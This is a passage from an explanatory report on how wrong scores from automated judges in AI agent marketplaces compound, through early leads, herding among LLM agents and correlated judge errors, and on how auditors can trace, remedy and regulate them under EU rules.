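The funded agents then supply the next round's data. If each does ten jobs, the scorer gains 450 records from bad agents and none from the ten good agents it rejected at the start. If the scorer trained its next grader on funded agents' work as examples of good work, a third of those examples would come from bad agents.

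Hiring software already learns from past selections in this way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. To build a model for a role, pymetrics used at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as positive examples. If the employer had chosen some of them badly, the model would learn from those choices too.

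### No work, no new evidence

The best evidence on what happens after a narrow rejection concerns people. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that gives early-career researchers a grant of €250,000 if their application ranks above a strict cut-off. Those just above and just below it had almost the same review scores, so any large difference in their later careers probably came from the grant:

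| | Just below the cut-off | Just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, yet the first grant had no detectable effect on their publications or citations. The narrow losers fell behind partly because fewer of them applied again. Among those who applied, 25 per cent of the narrow losers won a grant, compared with 44 per cent of the narrow winners. If the narrow losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25 per cent success rate, about 15 per cent of all narrow losers would have won instead of 10, so applying less often explains roughly a third of the gap.

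This was one programme in one country, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British medical researchers, also found that early winners later raised more research income. They did not publish more overall, although women who won improved their citations.

An error can lead an operator to stop paying to run an AI agent, and a market's rules can make the damage permanent. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), a test market where 25 AI agents hire one another, the buyer inspects the finished work and the seller's record, then pays between half and the full price. The payment goes into the seller's record, so a seller who is underpaid for good work loses money now and may get lower payments later. Every six rounds, the software removes the poorest agent, which then can't repair its record, and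 copies the richest.

### Early leads grow

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "reputation capture" for a loop in which well-rated agents attract more work, which brings them more ratings, whatever their quality. To see how strong such a loop can be, suppose two equally good agents start with one point each. A lottery assigns each new job, with each agent's chance equal to its share of the points, and the winner earns another point.

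An agent's long-run share of the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. So in half of such markets, luck alone gives one of the two agents more than three-quarters of the work. One undeserved point at the start raises an agent's expected share from 50 to 67 per cent. If both agents already have 100 points, the same point raises it only to 50.2 per cent. In a market like this, an auditor should check the earliest marks first.

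*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested cumulative advantage on 14,341 people, using a website that offered 48 unknown songs. Some visitors chose songs without knowing what others had downloaded, which gave a measure of each song's appeal. Other visitors saw download counts. In each of two experiments, the researchers split the visitors who saw counts into eight separate "worlds", all starting with counts of zero.

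Different songs succeeded in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Success was also more unequal when visitors could see the download counts. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. A follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), distorted the popularity information, which weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success and led visitors to download fewer songs overall.

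Those experiments involved only people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 168,480 AI agents running on 13 models. Each agent had an invented persona with musical tastes. It saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had one world of 1,440 agents without counts and 16 worlds of 720 agents with them. In eight of the 16, the most recommended songs were at the top of the list.

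Agents that saw the counts moved much further from their independent choices than people had. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times the human figure when songs were in random order, and four times when they were ranked by popularity. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, for 12 of the 13 models when songs were in random order and for all 13 when they were ranked by popularity.

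More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when songs were ranked by popularity. The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to music while the agents read lyrics. All the agents in each world also ran on the same model, so agents in a marketplace with many different models might herd less.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) divided the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, into four equal groups by the date of their first post. Agents in the earliest group received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 33, 16 and 1.9 in the later groups. Early success may have led to further success, but the first agents also had less competition and more time to collect votes, and their users may have been more skilled.

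Adding more raters doesn't necessarily help. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when agents take in only a narrow part of what others say, the group is worth a limited number of independent opinions, however large it gets. The paper's controlled tests agreed with this prediction.

### Shared judges and copied scores

A good agent that one marketplace rejects by mistake can try another. If three marketplaces each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good agents, and their errors are independent, all three reject only one good agent in 1,000. If they all use the same judge in the same way, they reject the same 10 per cent.

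The pymetrics data, which covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, shows a similar pattern for people. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 per cent of people who applied to four positions got a negative recommendation for all four. At the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, independent decisions would have produced about 3 per cent. These applicants may have chosen stricter employers than average, but the researchers also made the comparison using each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, they still found more people rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce.

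They then made the same comparison with data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, the number of applicants rejected by every employer they applied to matched the number expected from independent decisions. This suggests that the excess at pymetrics came from the shared vendor, although the two datasets differ in other ways. Most employers had their own pymetrics model, but the models used the same stored game results. Pymetrics reused these results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant many times.

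As with panels of judges, using models from different developers may not make the errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

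Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the applicant was unsuitable for the job.

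A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model built to make decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Human raters also disagreed about some of the work, which may explain part of the overlap.

Copied scores, like those of some Bittensor validators, contain the same errors as the originals. A second marketplace that imports Tern's score of 89.5 adds no new check of Tern's work.

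### When errors fade

Errors shrink if new evidence keeps arriving that does not depend on the old score. Suppose an agent's first ten marks were 10 points too low on average. After 30 more jobs with correct marks, its average is 2.5 points too low. Hashemi and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the original music experiment in which popularity moved closer to appeal as downloads accumulated. Visitors could tell by listening whether they liked a song, so their choices added information that the download counts lacked. Hashemi and colleagues report that their AI agents were less able to correct an early error.

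In the funding example, suppose clients judge the results for themselves, and each round exposes half of the remaining bad agents. After three rounds, about six of the 45 are left, and they hold 6 per cent of the filled places. But the ten good agents that the grader rejected have no clients, so their scores don't improve. Client feedback therefore corrects undeserved passes much faster than undeserved rejections. The feedback is also less useful if clients see an agent's score before rating its work, or if the faulty judge marks the new jobs too.

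*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that better researchers should win more grants, but suggests that accumulated advantage may exceed the real differences in quality between researchers.

Researchers also disagree about whether sharing an algorithm does harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere. It argues that combining several algorithms into one that everybody uses can work at least as well as using them separately.

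The simulation by Kim and colleagues partly supports the critics. When each firm had one place to fill, firms hired the best people when they used the newest and most accurate models, even though these models' errors were correlated. Applicants who found a job also got one they liked better when all firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. For an auditor, then, a shared judge is not a fault in itself. But even if the judge is accurate overall, a good agent whose work it always scores too low has no other judge to try.

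### Tracing the damage

The auditor first needs a map of where the score came from and where it is used. For each scoring system, the map lists the judge's developer and version, its instructions, any imported ratings, and every marketplace, router or badge that uses the result. Bommasani and colleagues built a simple map by matching model identifiers, and found 42 models that more than one employer used, linking 142 pairs of employers. They warn that one model may have had several identifiers, so there could have been more links. With the scorer's permission, an auditor can look for unlisted links by changing a test agent's score and checking which other sites then change their scores for that agent.

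Replay then shows what the error did:

1. Correct the mark for every agent with the same fault.
2. Recompute the scores, ranks and payouts for that round.
3. Carry the corrected scores into the next round and repeat.
4. Do the same for each system on the map that used the scores.

Step 3 soon reaches jobs that Tern would have won but that never took place, so they have no marks. The auditor can estimate the marks from Tern's other work and report a range, but this part of the replay is a simulation and needs a separate label in the report.

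Replay was easier at pymetrics because its models always give the same record the same score. The company ran the stored records of 939 applicants through 495 models, including models for positions they had never applied to. Every applicant would have received a positive recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited the replay to positions that similar applicants had chosen, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

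The auditor should replay the actual error, because random errors of the same size may do far less damage. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, instead of the most influential ones, the overall ranking barely changed.

The last step is to count the agents and the money. Suppose the date fault cost 51 agents marks over three months, and the marketplace has a fixed number of contracts worth $2,000 a month:

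| What the auditor counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents with at least one wrong mark | 51 |
| Agents that should have had a contract but did not | 12 |
| Agents that held those contracts instead | 12 |
| Money that went to the wrong agents | 12 × $2,000 × 3 = $72,000 |
| Agents that a second marketplace hid after importing the scores | 9 |

The auditor should make this count separately for each kind of contract, because a total can hide large differences. Across all pymetrics positions, 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants got a positive recommendation, a gap within the usual American guideline for hiring discrimination. But about 11 per cent of the positions with enough data fell outside the guideline for Black applicants, and those positions had received 39,986 applications from Black applicants.

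### Containing the next error

A scorer can limit how far an error spreads by giving trial jobs to randomly chosen rejected agents, including those far below the threshold. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jain, Creel and Wilson that argues for randomising scarce allocations that rely on machine learning. In the funding example, though, only ten of the 865 rejected agents are good, so 100 random trials would find about one of them. If seven of the ten are among the 60 agents closest to passing, trials for those 60 would give all seven another chance. The scorer would still need some random trials across the whole group to estimate how many good agents it misses further down.

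The scorer can also weaken the link between old scores and new decisions. For every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, listing songs by popularity moved the agents further from their independent choices than listing them in random order with their counts, by 65 per cent on average. A marketplace could list agents in random order when their scores are too close to separate. Bol and colleagues question whether reviewers should see an applicant's earlier awards, and suggest telling applicants who narrowly missed out how close they came so that they apply again. The scorer could likewise hide old scores from graders and tell operators how far their agents fell below the threshold.

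The case for caps, delayed payment and expiry dates rests here on arithmetic rather than trials with agents. Each also has a cost:

- *Caps.* If no agent can take more than 60 per cent of the work, its rival keeps producing evidence. But if the leader really succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the rival 85 per cent, giving the rival 40 per cent of the work lowers the overall success rate from 95 to 91 per cent.
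- *Delayed payment.* Funding 45 bad agents at $2,000 each costs $90,000. If the scorer pays half at the start and the rest after an independent check that catches 60 per cent of them, the cost falls to $63,000. Honest operators have to wait for half of their money.
- *Expiry.* If marks expire after 90 days, Tern's 62 disappears even if Tern gets no work. So do the marks of an agent that deserved a low score, so the scorer should treat an agent with no current marks as unproven and offer it a small trial job.

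Expiry works only if it also applies to copies of the score. A marketplace that imported Tern's score of 89.5 may keep showing it long after the original expires, so every exported score should include the date of the work it measures and an expiry date.

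## Who answers for a wrong score, and how it is put right

Once an audit confirms that the judge misread Tern's date format, someone has to correct the mark, and someone may have to pay for the damage. Tern's operator lost a contract, and the client that hired a lower-quality agent instead may have a faulty ledger. If the error had raised Tern's score, a competitor would have lost the contract. Wrong scores can also harm members of the public, such as people whose benefit claims an agent handles badly, who never saw the agent's score or agreed to rely on it.

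Several parties could be responsible:

| Party | What it controls | When it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | The judge, formula and threshold in use | By default |
| Supplier of the judge model | The model and its updates | It changed the model without notice or overstated its accuracy |
| Validators and other raters | The scores they submit | They copied, invented or sold scores |
| Whoever relies on the score | How much weight the score gets | They ignored a known fault, or used the score for something it does not measure |

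An operator should be able to complain to the scorer first, because an outsider usually can't tell which party made the mistake. The scorer can then claim against its supplier if their contract allows it.

### Notice and appeal in difficult cases

In an ordinary dispute, the affected person gets notice of the decision, the reasons for it and a chance to appeal. This requires the scorer to know whom to contact, but many owners of agents in the ERC-8004 registry are known only by a wallet address. The scorer can still send the notice to the agent's service address and post it beside the score. It can also accept an appeal signed with the wallet's private key, which proves that the appellant controls the wallet without revealing a name. The signature doesn't prove whether the appellant also owns the agents that gained from the error, so the oversight body may want the appellant's name in confidence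 before any money is transferred.

If nobody responds, the scorer should still correct the score, because clients rely on it. It should also set aside any money owed and hold it for a fixed period. Bouzoukas proposes that shops for agent add-ons verify who published each one. A marketplace could run a similar check only on agents that compete for valuable contracts and let the rest stay anonymous.

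Experts may not have time to review every appeal individually. Suppose 3,000 operators appeal after a change of judge, and each wants ten jobs reviewed. At 20 minutes per job, the reviews would take 10,000 hours. But if 2,400 of the appeals mention the same date format, experts can examine a random sample of those jobs to check whether the fault is real. If it is, the marketplace can correct it for every agent, including those whose operators never complained. Reviewing the other 600 appeals would take 2,000 hours, and those with a contract at stake should come first. An AI model can help sort the appeals, but the judge that made the mistake should not decide them.

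Software can write an appeal for almost nothing, so operators may contest every score below 90. A deposit that is lost when an appeal fails would discourage this. If a successful appeal wins a $2,000 contract and the deposit is $100, appealing pays only if the chance of success is above 100/2,100, or about 5 per cent. However, a deposit is hardest on small operators, and the EU's platform rules require complaints to be free. A limit on how many appeals an operator can lose each month would be fairer, if the marketplace knows which agents belong to that operator.

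A protocol with no company behind it has no complaints office, but it can still be served with a lawsuit. In 2022, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by votes of its token holders. The court let the agency deliver its papers through the website's help chat and a post in the online forum. It treated the DAO as an association that can be sued, and in 2023 it imposed a penalty of about $643,000 after nobody defended the case. The judgment concerned unlawful trading and would not have helped an operator who needed a score recalculated.

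For a scoring protocol, the oversight body should look for whoever can still change the result. On Bittensor, this may be the validators who hold most of the stake, or the subnet's owner. The ERC-8004 ledger keeps a rating even after it is revoked, so the practical remedy is for each marketplace to leave the bad rating out of its average.

### The nearest rules

The closest law on rankings is *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* of the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2019), which protects businesses that sell to consumers through online platforms. A platform must state the main criteria behind its ranking and explain their relative importance. It must also give at least 15 days' notice of new terms, with narrow exceptions, and changes that break this rule are void. The platform cannot apply new terms retroactively unless the law requires it or the change benefits the businesses.

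A platform that restricts a business's listing must give reasons that refer to the specific facts. Under the preamble, lowering a listing's rank is one kind of restriction. Businesses can complain free of charge and must get an individual answer. The platform must publish how many complaints it received, how long they took and how they ended.

Tern's operator may not have these rights, because Tern's clients are firms and the regulation excludes services that only connect businesses with each other. If the rights did apply, the operator could ask why a new judge had re-marked finished jobs, although the marketplace might reply that a new judge is not a change of terms. The regulation's complaints rules also exempt small enterprises (fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets). A leaderboard that ranks agents without a contract with their operators does not meet the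 regulation's definition of a platform.

The regulation is still in force, but it will probably change soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal it, arguing that the Digital Services Act had made much of it redundant. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands objected in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* that full repeal would leave loopholes in legal protection. Member states agreed a joint position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, this position would repeal only parts of the regulation. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position, so it is still unclear which articles will survive.

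Repeal would also affect the Digital Markets Act, which takes its definition of an online intermediation service from the regulation. In *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, Göhsl (2026) argues that legislators should use the occasion to rewrite the definition, because AI agents can fall outside it. A shopping agent can buy from a retailer's website without its provider having a contract with the retailer, so it can steer business between sellers without the provider having to explain its choices to them.

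A second rule concerns scores that other people act on. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

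The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the scorer, and the bank generally could not give her one. Where the GDPR allows such decisions, the person can demand human review, state a point of view and contest the result.

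When other firms hire agents based on the marketplace's scores, the marketplace is in much the same position as SCHUFA. But the GDPR protects natural persons, so a company that runs Tern can't rely on the judgment. A self-employed operator would have to persuade a court that a score for the software also evaluates the person. The Court's reasoning suggests a different answer for public protocols, because a marketplace that uses ERC-8004 ratings can see every one of them and so, unlike the bank, can explain the result. The legislative package that would cut back the platform regulation would also amend the GDPR, so an auditor should check the final text before relying on the judgment.

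Two other EU laws supervise scorers directly, but only in finance. Under the Credit Rating Agencies Regulation of 2009, as amended, a rating agency has to register with ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. ESMA can inspect and fine the agency but cannot interfere with the content of its ratings. The agency must:

- test its methods against past results
- invite comments for a month before a material change of method
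- review the affected ratings within six months of the change
- tell a rated company the result and the main grounds a full working day before publication, so that the company can point out factual errors
- report errors in its methods to ESMA and the affected companies, and publish any that affected ratings

A day's warning would have let Tern's operator point out the date format before the contract went elsewhere. Investors and rated companies can also sue a rating agency for damages, but only if it broke the rules intentionally or through gross negligence.

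The Benchmarks Regulation of 2016 followed the scandal over LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' estimates. Some banks had submitted false estimates because their traders stood to profit from the result. Bittensor validators with an interest in certain miners face a similar temptation. The regulation makes one named administrator responsible for each benchmark, even if others supply the data. Staff who had no part in the disputed matter must investigate complaints, and financial firms need a written plan for what to do if a benchmark they use changes materially or disappears. Since January 2026, the regulation has applied mainly to the more significant benchmarks.

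Neither of these laws covers scores for agents. The duty to name an administrator would be the most useful to copy, because it settles in advance who must answer for a wrong score. It would also be the hardest to apply to a protocol that has no owner.

### Published criteria and gaming

An operator who doesn't know the criteria cannot tell which one went wrong. The woman in the SCHUFA case knew her score but could not check the calculation. Published criteria also let rivals and researchers find faults the scorer missed, and show honest operators what to improve.

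They also show dishonest operators how to raise a score without doing better work. On nullpath, for example, the published points show exactly how many fake jobs an operator needs for immediate payment. Publishing the signs that a scorer uses to spot fake raters would be worse, because cheats could avoid them.

The harm from disclosure depends on what the scorer discloses. Operators who know that the marketplace averages ten marks still have to earn better marks or fool the judge, but if they know next month's test ledgers, their agents can memorise the answers. Secrecy also protects less than scorers tend to claim. An operator with fifty agents can vary their work and watch how the scores change, while an operator with one agent learns very little this way. A secret formula may therefore favour the operators best placed to manipulate it.

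Regulation (EU) 2019/1150 bars platforms from citing their commercial interests as a reason to withhold their main ranking criteria. But they do not have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results.

One compromise is to show the auditor everything and the public only the main criteria. The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see.

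This leaves Tern's operator relying on an auditor whose reasoning it cannot fully check and who may miss a mistake that any bookkeeper would notice. Each operator should therefore see its own jobs, their marks and the judge's stated reasons, except where these would reveal a hidden test. The scorer can publish test tasks and fraud rules once it stops using them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

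If only the auditor sees everything, the auditor's independence matters even more. Credit ratings are a cautionary example. Investors used to pay for them, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

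Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For about half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

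An oversight body could copy the whole arrangement by collecting a fee from every scorer, assigning auditors at random, and having a second auditor repeat part of each audit.

Existing rules require less than this. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor must not sell related services to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. New York City's rules on hiring software exclude auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the company. In both cases, the audited company still picks and pays the auditor.

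Auditors of agent scores can have a further conflict of interest if they use AI models. An auditor's model may share the judge's errors if the same developer made both. That developer also has an interest in the result if it supplies models to the scored agents.

### From finding to remedy

The date fault affected 51 agents. For three months, it sent 12 of the marketplace's 120 monthly contracts to the wrong agents, and each misdirected contract was worth $2,000. Suppose the same 12 agents lost out to the same 12 rivals each month. The next awards are five days away.

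1. *Grade the severity.* The oversight body should define the grades before any audit begins. Here, a minor fault changes scores but no payouts, a serious one changes payouts, and a critical one is also still active or has spread to other systems. This fault misdirects a tenth of the contracts every month, and a second marketplace has imported the scores, so it is critical.
2. *Freeze only what could change.* Stopping all 120 awards would delay $240,000 and hurt operators whom the fault never affected. A quick replay suggests that up to 20 contracts could change hands. The marketplace therefore awards the other 100 on time, holds back the 20, worth $40,000, for at most ten days, and pays for all work already done.
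3. *Rescore.* The date format appears in 400 stored jobs. Experts re-mark all of them without seeing the old marks, which takes about 133 hours, and the marketplace recomputes every score. Of the 20 contracts on hold, 12 go to different agents than before and eight do not.
4. *Tell those who relied on the scores.* The marketplace writes to the operators of the 51 agents, the 12 operators who are about to lose contracts, and the clients of the 36 contracts that went to the wrong agents. It also sends the corrected scores to the second marketplace, which had hidden nine agents, and asks it to confirm that it has replaced its copies. Bouzoukas wants add-on shops to act within a stated time and notify users when they remove an add-on for abuse. A scorer could set itself a similar deadline, such as 48 hours.
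5. *Repay or recover money.* The wrong agents received $72,000, but the other operators did not lose that much, because they also avoided the cost of doing the work. If a contract costs $800 to carry out, each of the 12 lost $1,200 a month, or $3,600 in all, and the marketplace owes them $43,200. Two of the agents have no known operator, so it pays out $36,000 and holds $7,200 for a year.
6. *Publish the finding.* The notice gives the fault, the dates, the number of agents affected, the sums involved and the correction. It also states how many operators had complained about the fault earlier and got nowhere. The operators' names stay confidential.
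7. *Test again.* The marketplace could have adjusted the judge to fit the 400 old jobs, so the auditor tests it on 299 new ledgers with a variety of date formats, the number that discovery sampling requires for a 1 per cent error limit. If the judge marks even one of them outside the agreed tolerance, experts mark the jobs of agents near the threshold until the marketplace finds the cause.

Step 5 is the most likely to cause a dispute. The 12 agents that got the contracts did the work in good faith, so their operators should keep the money. But if one of those operators had posed as a client and sent its rivals ledgers in the awkward date format, the marketplace could reclaim that operator's $3,600 profit. On a blockchain, where payments are usually irreversible, the marketplace might have to deduct the sum from later payouts.

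Compensation doesn't replace the three months of jobs missing from the 12 agents' records, so the marketplace should also offer each of them a few trial jobs.
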